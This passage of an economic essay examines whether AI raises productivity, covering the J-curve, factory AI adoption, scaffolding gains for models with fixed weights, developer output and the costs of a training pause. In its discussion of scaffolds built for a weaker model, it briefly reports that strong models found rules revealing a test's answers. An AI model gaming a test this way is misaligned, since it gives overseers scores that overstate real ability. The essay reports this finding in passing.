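With this multiplier, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find in the 2021 version of their paper that American total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017, down from 22% in their 2018 draft. Software accounts for most of the gap. According to their slides from a 2022 workshop, counting the missing assets tied to software raises the 2016 productivity level by 12.4%, and counting those tied to hardware raises it by 3.7%. Investment in hardware had slowed by then, which had begun to make official figures overstate productivity growth, as the model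 predicts for the later phase.

Correcting for uncounted investment does not explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. The adjusted productivity level was already 11.3% above the official one at the end of that year, so uncounted investment had also been large during the boom. The slowdown is slightly bigger in the corrected figures.

AI had small effects at the time. Companies invested an estimated $26 billion to $39 billion in it in 2016. For American GDP to be understated by just 0.55% the following year, uncounted investment would have had to be about three to four times that amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this plausible but noted that AI spending in earlier years had been too small to matter.

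If the multiplier of 10 is right, complements make up nine tenths of the value of computers in use. For a technology with a fixed core, the same share would mean that most of the value lies in things people could go on improving. But the estimates come from decades when computers were improving very fast, and firms might have built less around a machine that never got better.

### Monopoly and bubbles

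In the model, firms have no power over prices and investors value them correctly. Suppose a software company has $100 million of assets and no special way of working, but investors value it at $300 million because its customers find it hard to switch to a rival. The statistical comparison would then attribute the extra $200 million to whatever this company owns more of than others do, probably software.

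Following the same companies over time gives a partial test, because it removes the effect of any lasting advantage, such as a permanent monopoly. For research and development, this lowered the estimate from $2.89 to $2.36 of market value per dollar, so most of the uncounted value remained. The test would miss a monopoly that grew along with a company's research spending. The paper has no such test for software, which matters most to the result.

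Bubbles are easier to detect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' year-by-year estimates of the value of research and development varied a great deal, in line with the stock market as a whole, which can swing suddenly. On 23 July 2026 the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value, according to 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, an article for the Chinese news service Yicai. That loss did not reflect any change in what their staff knew about running the companies.

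A few companies can also dominate the total. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) points out that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. Their value more than tripled, while that of other companies rose by about half. The accuracy of any estimate of the uncounted assets around AI based on today's share prices would therefore depend mainly on whether investors are right about those seven.

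The multiplier affects the height of the J-curve but not its timing, which comes from investment data. Because the error in each year's growth is proportional to λ/z − 1, the 15.9% gap can be rescaled for other multipliers. A multiplier of 5 shrinks it to about 7%. The Goldman Sachs estimate of at least $1.70 of intangible investment per dollar of hardware would imply a multiplier of 2.7 and a gap of about 3%. The 2002 estimate of $12 has a standard error of $4, so it is consistent with values from about $4 to $20, and a multiplier of 20 would raise the gap to more than 35%. The 15.9% figure is therefore stronger evidence that uncounted assets exist than of how large they are.

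Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. They found that official figures understated US productivity growth by as much as 1.6 percentage points a year, mostly because of software. The errors were much smaller in Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They conclude that American firms invested more in digital technology and in reorganizing around it. American technology companies may also have had more market power, and it is impossible to separate the two explanations using stock prices alone.

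Some of Bounfour and colleagues' estimates for individual countries were below 1, which would mean that buying software destroyed other assets. They treated these estimates as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries. Replacing implausibly low values while keeping high ones pushes the results upwards, although they report that setting the low values to 1 instead did not change their conclusions. If estimates based on market values can be low enough to imply negative assets, others could presumably be too high.

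### The statistics after a core stops improving

The equation has no term for the quality of the core, so it still applies after the core stops improving. Suppose that when this happens, a country's official output is $1,000 billion a year and its firms are spending another $50 billion a year on uncounted complements. They maintain this spending for five years, while there are still good layouts and programs to develop. They then cut it by $10 billion each year until it reaches $10 billion a year, enough to maintain what they have built.

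As the spending falls, workers return to making things that the accounts include. This alone raises official output by about 1% a year for four years, with no change in true productivity. The equation gives a slightly higher figure for the first of those years. Uncounted investment is 5% of output and falls by 20%, so if capital is growing by 3%, official productivity growth is too high by 0.05 × 23, or 1.15 percentage points. The error in growth disappears once spending and the stock of assets have settled down.

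The official figures would therefore look best just as firms were running out of complements worth inventing. Someone relying on them might think complementary innovation was speeding up when it was nearly over. They could make the opposite mistake in the first years after the core stopped improving. If firms had been waiting for a better core and rebuilt as soon as they knew it would not come, the surge in uncounted work would depress official productivity.

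These phases can last a long time. Syverson, writing in 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organization, says that official figures could understate productivity for well over a decade after some earlier technologies arrived. A slump or boom in measured productivity in the years after the core stops improving would therefore be weak evidence of how much value the core would eventually gain.

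How long the later gains last depends on how quickly the uncounted assets lose value. Bounfour and colleagues assume that organizational capital, such as established ways of working, loses 40% of its value each year. At that rate, only about a fifth would be left after three years without upkeep. But some of this loss probably happens because new equipment makes old procedures obsolete, and that part would stop if the core no longer changed. Complements built around a fixed core might therefore keep their value longer than those in the historical data.

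### How long firms take to gain

Some of the lag can be seen inside firms without relying on stock prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found in 2003 that large American firms gained considerably more from computers over several years than from one year to the next. This fits the idea that firms need time to build complements. But the computers were also improving, so the longer comparison does not isolate what firms learned to do with the same machines.

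The best evidence on AI comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021 and a separate set of about 55,000 manufacturing firms followed from 2012. The AI predates ChatGPT and was mostly software for tasks such as inspecting products with cameras and predicting when equipment would fail. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021 and that managers most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as obstacles.

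The early effects were negative, but their estimated size depends heavily on the method. The table compares plants or firms whose AI use differs by one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on total factor productivity |
|---|---|
| Different plants in 2021, with detailed controls | 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
| Plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise | 44% lower |

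The last method is meant to account for the fact that well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the productivity lost through adoption. McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. The plants that did not report this obstacle used about 0.08 standard deviations more AI and produced about 6% less per worker. If the extra AI caused all of that difference, a full standard deviation more AI would cut output per worker by more than half and total factor productivity by 44%.

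This calculation magnifies the difference between the two groups about twelvefold, so a small unrelated difference could produce a huge apparent loss. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in workshops that make custom products and in firms with a single plant, where having the expertise did not lead to more AI use, and found no clear link between expertise and productivity. Even so, the 44% applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose decision depended on expertise, and they do not consider it typical. A loss of 1 to 2% is a more sensible figure for the average adopter.

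Part of the loss at plants that adopted AI was real disruption, whereas the dip in the J-curve model comes mainly from intangible investment that the accounts leave out. The plants accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut their workforce. Their profits also fell, but this is weaker evidence of disruption, because accountants deduct the cost of designing new processes from profit whether or not production is disrupted.

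Firms that used more AI in 2017 did slightly better over the next four years. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by 0.8% more, sales by 0.5% more and sales per worker by 0.3% more. The rise in sales per worker is less than a fifth of the earlier 2% loss, so the average surviving firm had apparently not made up its losses by 2021. This comparison is rough because the two figures measure productivity differently. The results also leave out firms that closed, and including them would probably lower the average.

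Young firms did better than old ones. By the study's estimates, the later gain in sales per worker was about 1% for a five-year-old firm and 0.3% for a 25-year-old one, and it disappeared for firms around 46 years old. Firms that focused on entering new markets also had smaller early losses, while a cost-cutting strategy did not help.

Old plants seem to have lost productivity partly because they gave up methods that had worked. After adopting AI, plants more than 25 years old were less likely to have shop-floor workers review production figures or to make sure everyone knew the targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping such practices explains about half of the loss. An earlier version of their paper from April, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), put the share at one third, so the exact figure is uncertain.

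In this respect the factories resemble the French cotton mills, where new mills outperformed old ones instead of old ones improving. But AI got much better between 2012 and 2021. Some firms may have recovered because they could buy better software, and the study cannot separate this effect from gains firms made by learning to use the software they already had.

### The dispute over American productivity in 2026

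In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that AI's payoff had begun to show in national statistics. He said that American productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He has also bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029, according to one of his co-authors in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

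Brynjolfsson was ahead in the bet by the spring. Bounfour and colleagues cite official figures showing productivity growth of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist, put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. The bet's outcome won't show what caused the growth.

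The timing suggests that AI did not start the recent acceleration in productivity. Syverson notes that productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, and that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far.

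The economist Philip Luck makes a more detailed case against an AI productivity boom in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Output has grown at about the same pace as before the pandemic, while hours worked have grown much more slowly. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth sped up. Luck thinks firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and have been letting their numbers shrink since. Growth in hours slowed most in the industries that had held on to the most workers, and none of six measures of AI exposure predicted where it slowed.

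Syverson compared sectors and found that those using more AI saw a larger rise in their contribution to productivity growth, but the link is weak and could be due to chance. It becomes more than twice as strong if he leaves out retail, which uses little AI and did very well, though he warns that dropping an inconvenient sector is poor statistical practice. He concludes that it is too early to say where AI is on the J-curve.

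Total factor productivity is the more useful test of whether a harvest has begun. Luck cites a Federal Reserve measure that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. It grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. Fortune (2026) reports a similar gap and notes that output per hour also grew faster than total factor productivity in the mid-1990s. The weak growth is evidence against a harvest, because official growth in total factor productivity should be unusually high during one. It does not show that AI is failing, because the J-curve model predicts weak official growth while firms are still building uncounted assets.

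This flexibility makes the theory less useful as a guide to current events, because a supporter can attribute low official productivity growth to investment and high growth to the returns on that investment. To test either reading, economists would need direct records of what firms spend on training and redesigning their work, which the accounts mostly lack.

Furman wrote in November 2026 that AI was probably starting to raise productivity, but that the signs were "debatable and not large". AI has had a clearer effect on spending. He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the stock market boom is included, and neither figure includes any productivity gain. In July he told 冯 that AI might have added half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019, a period in which productivity rose by about 14%.

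He nevertheless expects larger gains, even from existing models. In the same interview he said that even if those models never improved again, people would still be using only a small part of what they can do. He roughly estimated that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a great deal, while others are losing productivity as they experiment and most have barely started. He did not say how he arrived at these estimates. If they are about right, further gains from today's models depend first on wider adoption, and the factory evidence suggests that many new adopters will lose productivity before they gain any.

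## What has been measured on AI models with unchanged weights

While a model's weights stay the same, engineers can make it cheaper and faster to run, improve its scaffolding, and connect it to more data and other software. Its users can also become more skilled and reorganize their work around it. Researchers have measured improvements in running costs and scaffolding on models with fixed weights, but the evidence on skill and reorganization comes from workplaces where the models kept improving.

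### Running costs

The best figures on running costs are for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run the same model again months later. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced a benchmark that repeatedly measures the cost of running such models on different chips. It explains that new chips bring a jump in performance every year, while better software brings smaller gains all the time.

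Using data from this benchmark, the chipmaker NVIDIA says that software changes cut the cost of running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on its Blackwell chips to as little as a fifth within about a month. On one system, the cost fell from around $0.30 to $0.06 per million tokens (the units of text a model processes), according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Says Blackwell Software Optimizations Cut DeepSeek V4 Token Costs*. NVIDIA reported that the cost of running gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, also fell to about a fifth over two months.

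NVIDIA sells the chips, and a fall of "up to" five times is a best case. That rate can't last, since a fivefold fall every month would make a model about 244 million times cheaper within a year. Most of the gain probably came from fitting the software to a new model for the first time. The gains from such tuning eventually run out, as they did for the matrix program.

The cost also depends heavily on the set-up. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives July 2026 estimates for one version of the model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at a target speed that some chips could not reach. For the NVIDIA systems that reached it, the estimates range from $1.41 to $5.92 per million tokens, depending on the chips. Even the lowest is more than twenty times NVIDIA's figure of $0.06.

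*The Price of Progress* measures the better-known fall in AI prices, which is the fall in the price of a given level of ability. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test in January and costs $10 per million tokens. By December, better software has cut the cost of running that model to $5, but a new, smaller model also scores 70 and costs $1. The price of a score of 70 has fallen by 90%, while the cost of running January's model has fallen by only half.

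### Which improvements leave the weights alone

Researchers noticed early that later work could improve a trained model a lot. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five types of improvement: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, solution selection and data generation. To compare them, they estimated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same gain in performance. Most of the improvements matched more than a fivefold increase in training computing power, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase.

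Some of these gains would not be available to a frozen model. Prompting, scaffolding and solution selection (choosing the best of several answers) can all work with unchanged weights, but data generation produces material for further training, which changes the weights. Tool use may or may not change the weights, because a developer can describe a web browser to the model in its instructions or train the model to use one. Davidson and his co-authors also ran no experiments of their own, and the models they covered are now far out of date.

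### One model, two scaffolds

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent controlled comparison. For each of several tests, the researchers chose one model, kept it fixed, and gave it a simple scaffold. The scaffold for the test on office documents was a program of about 130 lines with three tools and a limit of 24 steps. The researchers then asked other AI models, here called builders, to improve the scaffold. Each builder could try its changes on practice tasks within a fixed budget. The researchers scored the finished scaffold on tasks the builder had never seen.

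The table gives scores out of 100. The improved scores are calculated from the share of the gap to a perfect score that the best builder closed.

| Test | Simple scaffold | Best improved scaffold | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about office documents | 34 | 76 | 63% |
| Research in a fixed collection of texts | 46 | 72 | 48% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 24 | 46 | 29% |

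Better scaffolding roughly doubled the score on two of the three tests, with the same weights. But the starting scaffolds were deliberately plain and performed no better than the weakest publicly available ones. A company that already had a good scaffold would gain less. The table shows only the best of five builders, and the weakest achieved almost nothing on two of the tests.

An estimate of what would happen if all models stopped improving should account for progress in the models that build the scaffolds. On the office documents, scaffolds built by the first of five successive GPT models closed 3% of the gap, and those built by the last closed 49%. Much of the improvement in scaffolding therefore depended on better models, just as the people who wrote new solvers for the 1999 computer had twenty years of faster machines to work on. People can write scaffolds too, so a halt would probably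 slow this kind of progress without ending it.

Some scaffolds raise a model's score by doing its work for it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build scaffolds for the weaker GPT-5.4-mini on four tests of reasoning about what people believe and want. The best scaffold raised its average score from 49% to 91%. Much of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, and on one of the tests the strong models found rules that revealed the answers. Such a scaffold could help a business process thousands of nearly identical forms, but it would be little help with other kinds of questions.

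### Whether scaffolds keep improving

*HarnessOpt-Bench* compares at most two points in time. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to tracking how a complement developed around a fixed core in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They ran one open-weight model under 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming scaffold, and tested the model on the same 50 software bugs twice under each release.

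Over several months of very active scaffold development, the model fixed between 23% and 39% of the bugs, depending on the scaffold release, with no significant upward trend. One of the earliest releases did best. The number of tokens used per bug rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones.

This result is discouraging, but it may understate what developers could do for a frozen model. Some releases added features unrelated to fixing bugs, such as support for other languages. Developers may also have tuned the later releases for newer models, much as some recent solvers seem to be tuned for modern hardware. The limit of ten minutes per bug could have hurt the later releases, which took more steps.

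Strong models seem to gain less from a better scaffold, which is another reason to expect a ceiling. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published results for the same models under different scaffolds. GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of a set of programming tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6% and 53.6%. The much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), an automated search tried ten new scaffolds for a model that already solved 70.8% of its tasks, and none did better.

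These results may reflect the tests more than the models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models under three scaffolds each. The two stronger models' scores varied by less than two percentage points across scaffolds, but they were already solving at least 95% of the tasks and had little room to improve. The weakest model's score varied by 7.5 points.

On a harder test, the strongest model can be the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and work with files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points across scaffolds, more than the score of either of the two smaller Claude models. This excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which could account for part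 of the difference. Strong models may therefore still gain a lot from scaffolding, but mainly on tasks they often fail.

The gain can also disappear when the test changes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of one set of programming tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. But the evaluation organization METR found in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that the same model did about equally well in Claude Code and in a very simple loop. METR suggests that this is partly because companies design such products for use with a person who checks the work, and nobody does that in its tests.

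Scaffolds often change the cost of an answer more than its quality. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three scaffolds and found up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task, while success rates for the same model differed by at most eight percentage points. In Dan and colleagues' tests, one scaffold used half as many tokens per solved task as another with the same model. A scaffold that lowers costs by using fewer tokens can make a frozen model more valuable even if the model solves no additional tasks.

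### Software built around the model

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives the most widely cited estimate of what complementary software could add to language models. It estimates that access to a model alone would let American workers complete about 15% of their tasks significantly faster at the same quality. Software built on top of such models would raise the share to between 47% and 56%, more than tripling the number of tasks that the same kind of model could speed up.

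Both figures are ratings of potential that people and an AI model made from written descriptions of tasks. Nobody timed any work. For the larger figure, the raters also imagined software that mostly did not exist yet. Somebody would still have to build it, companies would have to buy it, and the time saved would have to be worth more than the cost. The estimate supports the view that most of a language model's uses depend on complements, but it doesn't measure how many of those uses would be worth the cost.

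Measured gains from individual connections are much smaller and not always positive. Among the cases that Zhang and colleagues collected, adding a code search tool raised several models' success on programming tasks by about two percentage points. When the software company Vercel cut the number of tools available to a model from 15 to 2, the model's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. The gain evidently depends on whether a connection suits the task, which has to be found by experiment, as the best layout for a cotton mill was.

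### From writing code to releasing software

Programming is the best place to look for gains from skill and reorganization, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which more than 70% of developers reported using AI every day in 2026. Most further gains in programming therefore have to come from existing users making more or better use of AI.

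*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

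Software users gained even less. In four large app stores, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, although most stores received more new apps. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need time to find them.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean extra code adds nothing without extra human effort, so 0.25 means one can only slightly replace the other.

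A simplified case with a single stage shows how tight this limit is. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, with both equal to 1 at the start. If they matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI raises C to 2.8, a gain of 180%, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by no more than 26%. If the company doubles the productivity of each hour of review and release work with C still at 2.8, H becomes 2 and output is 127% above its starting level.

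Where human work is the bottleneck, a better model for writing code would add almost nothing, and the same is true of complements that only produce more code, such as better scaffolding and lower running costs. Reorganizing work around the existing model could add a great deal. How much it adds depends on whether companies can speed up the human stages, and the estimates do not show that they can.

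### How one company doubled its output of code

He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year, as measured by pull requests (proposed changes to code). In records covering 802 developers, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

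Not all of that increase was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI had made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used it more. This is consistent with people learning to use the tools, but developers who write a lot of code also use AI a lot, so higher output could explain some of the heavier use. Two stricter methods put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically firm. The researchers think these methods miss part of a gain that grows over time.

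Review soon became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company responded by giving much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality had at least not collapsed, but this is a weak test because it would miss undiscovered faults and code that is hard to maintain.

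Adoption raised output by 44% in software projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. Newer projects also use more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the cause. Still, the factories showed a similar pattern, with new plants gaining more from electric motors than old ones. If the pattern holds elsewhere, part of the value of today's models will come only as companies replace their old software.

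Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the company's main AI tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The AI cost per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. This cost was still small next to a programmer's salary, but it reduces the net value of the extra output, which would rise if running costs fell.

### No leading model has stood still

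Neither study can show how much programmers would have gained from one unchanged model. Three new Claude models came out during the ten months in which the company doubled its output. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of these releases from that of accumulated use, but concluded that their data could not do this. When they added an imaginary release in August 2025, a month with no new model, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains from AI tools followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that better models accounted for much of the gain.

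The same problem affects nearly all evidence from real workplaces, including evidence from the factories that used AI before ChatGPT. Users of leading models usually move to a newer one within months, long before they have learned all that the old one can do. Nobody has watched a leading model stay in use unchanged for years, so nobody has measured how long its users would keep finding better ways to work with it. The longest tests on fixed weights cover months and measure success on set tasks, not value to a business.

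Open-weight models would make a longer study possible, because their weights remain available after newer models appear. A company could keep some teams on one model for several years and let them change everything else. Those teams might fall behind, which is probably why no company seems to have tried it.

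## What the evidence implies for AI models frozen by a pause

A pause on training could keep the leading AI models in use for years with the same weights, which has not happened so far. Judging by earlier technologies, those models would keep gaining value for some time. A pause could still mean losing a lot of value, because better models might have gained much more. Both the gain and the loss also depend on what the pause stops.

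### What different pauses would freeze

*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several ways to define a pause. Governments could hold each company at its present level or let other companies catch up with the leader. They could also ban models beyond a certain level of dangerous ability, or limit how many chips a company may hold or how much computing power it may use for a training run.

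*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Companies could continue running existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

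Under a limit on training runs, developers might still be able to change the weights of existing models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than the original training, so a company could keep updating its models for years if the limit applies to each run separately. If the original training counts towards the total, though, a model already over the limit could never change again.

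Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on their plan and proposes sending new chips only to monitored data centres.

Some proposals would restrict complements too. *Article VIII* of a draft treaty covers advances in making AI chips, as well as improvements in the methods used to create frontier models if those improvements make AI more efficient to deploy or use. Read broadly, it could apply to software that makes existing models cheaper to run. The campaign group PauseAI suggests banning publication of some "runtime innovations" because they could greatly extend what existing models can do.

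The table shows what could still change as a pause becomes broader. Each row adds to the restrictions in the rows above it.

| What the pause stops | Weights of existing models | Running costs | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Can change through fine-tuning | Can fall | Can improve |
| Fine-tuning | Fixed | Can fall | Can improve |
| Research on algorithms and efficiency | Fixed | Can fall through cheaper chips and competition | Depends on how the rules define research |
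| Advances in chips | Fixed | Can fall mainly through competition | Depends on how the rules define research |

Companies could run more copies of existing models in every case, as long as they could get more chips. They could also use chips that would have gone into training, which would probably lower prices for a while.

Recent steps by AI companies fall well short of any of these. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, which is one of five principles discussed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The core keeps improving under a speed limit, and a delay of a few months gives users little time to reorganize.

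### Why rising value does not make a pause cheap

Frozen models could gain a great deal of value during a pause and still be worth far less than the models companies would otherwise have built. We measure the gain by comparing the frozen models' value at two dates, but measuring the loss from a pause requires comparing them with the models it prevented. Evidence of a gain therefore doesn't show that the loss is small, although people often use it to argue this.

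Suppose AI is worth 20 a year when the pause begins, and users could get 100 a year out of the same models if they had all the right complements. Suppose also that they close 15% of the remaining gap each year. The gap starts at 80, so the value rises by 12 in the first year, to 32. After five years the value is about 64, more than three times the starting value.

Without the pause, better models raise the ceiling by 20% at the start of each year, and users again close 15% of the gap. In the first year the ceiling is 120 and value reaches 35, only 3 more than with the pause. By the fifth year the ceiling is 249 and that year's value is about 114, about 50 more than with the pause.

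The result depends heavily on how fast models would otherwise have improved:

| Yearly growth of the ceiling without a pause | Value in year five without a pause | Value in year five with a pause | Value forgone in year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74 | 64 | 10 |
| 20% | 114 | 64 | 50 |
| 50% | 256 | 64 | 192 |

Evidence from factories, containers and old computers can help estimate the 64, because it concerns how far and how fast users catch up with a given core. It is almost no help in estimating the growth of the ceiling, which depends on what AI companies would have achieved without a pause.

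Supporters of a pause can accept that it would be expensive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up beneficial AI abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They still support it because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

### Forecasts by Mollick, Moll and Imas, and Korinek

Ethan Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton that the AI of late 2025 would cause ten more years of disruption. He had just noted that a billion people were using generative AI every week, some of them for companionship or help with school. He later added that organizations still had to rethink their processes and move beyond chatbots. His forecast supports the idea that frozen models would keep changing the economy. But it isn't evidence of how much would be lost by pausing, and disruption includes losses as well as gains.

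The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas also expect slow effects, arguing in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that AI will affect growth with "long and variable lags". They consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They note that this would already be massive, since an economy growing by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. Double-digit growth would require several things at once, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued heavy spending on whatever AI automates. Their baseline can't serve as a forecast for frozen models, because Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively.

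Long lags would, however, reduce the value lost in the early years of a pause. If users in the example closed only 5% of the gap each year, value after five years would be 38 with the pause and 57 without it, so the loss in the fifth year would be 19 instead of 50. Most of the loss would come later, if the pause lasted that long.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, make it possible to separate better models from wider use. Their approximate formula for AI's effect on total factor productivity is

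rise in productivity ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is labour's share of national income, m is the share of work tasks that AI affects, d is how much of that work people actually do with AI, and a is the productivity gain each time, in logarithms. The first two rows below use their figures for the middle one of their three scenarios, which they call "substantial". The other rows apply the formula to AI that has stopped improving.

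| Case | Tasks affected (m) | Use of AI on them (d) | Gain per use (a) | Rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.3% |
| 2030, AI keeps improving | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 3.2% |
| 2030, m and a frozen, use still grows | 14% | 40% | 0.35 | 1.2% |
| m and a frozen, everyone uses AI on every affected task | 14% | 100% | 0.35 | 2.9% |

If m and a were frozen, AI's contribution would quadruple by 2030, from 0.3% to 1.2%, but the economy would miss nearly two thirds of the gain it could have had without the freeze. Even complete adoption would not quite make up the shortfall.

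The calculation probably underestimates the gain from frozen models. The 14% figure comes from records of how people used Anthropic's Claude models in late 2025, so it leaves out tasks that the same models could handle with better software. If new complements raised m to 20%, the gain in 2030 would be 1.7% instead of 1.2%. Reorganization could also raise a. Korinek and colleagues treat m and a as measures of AI's progress, but both partly depend on complements.

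The paper's "modest" scenario comes closest to a fixed core, because the gain per use stays constant, although the share of affected tasks still rises. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher in this scenario than it would be without AI. In the "extreme" scenario it is 32% higher, but this would probably require AI that improves itself, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion page to the paper. A pause would aim to prevent such self-improvement. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

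In the extreme scenario, nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital, because workers' total income is almost the same as it would be without AI. Unemployment reaches 11.9%. A pause would forgo the extra output and also avoid the upheaval.

In other calculations, better models add less to output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes one in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, but GDP rises by only 19% over decades because the remaining work becomes the bottleneck. If that is right, a pause would mean giving up much less output than the extreme scenario implies.

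### The benefits a pause would give up

GDP may miss the most important benefit that better AI could provide, which is longer life. The strongest recent argument of this kind is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance, so delaying AI would also lead to deaths.

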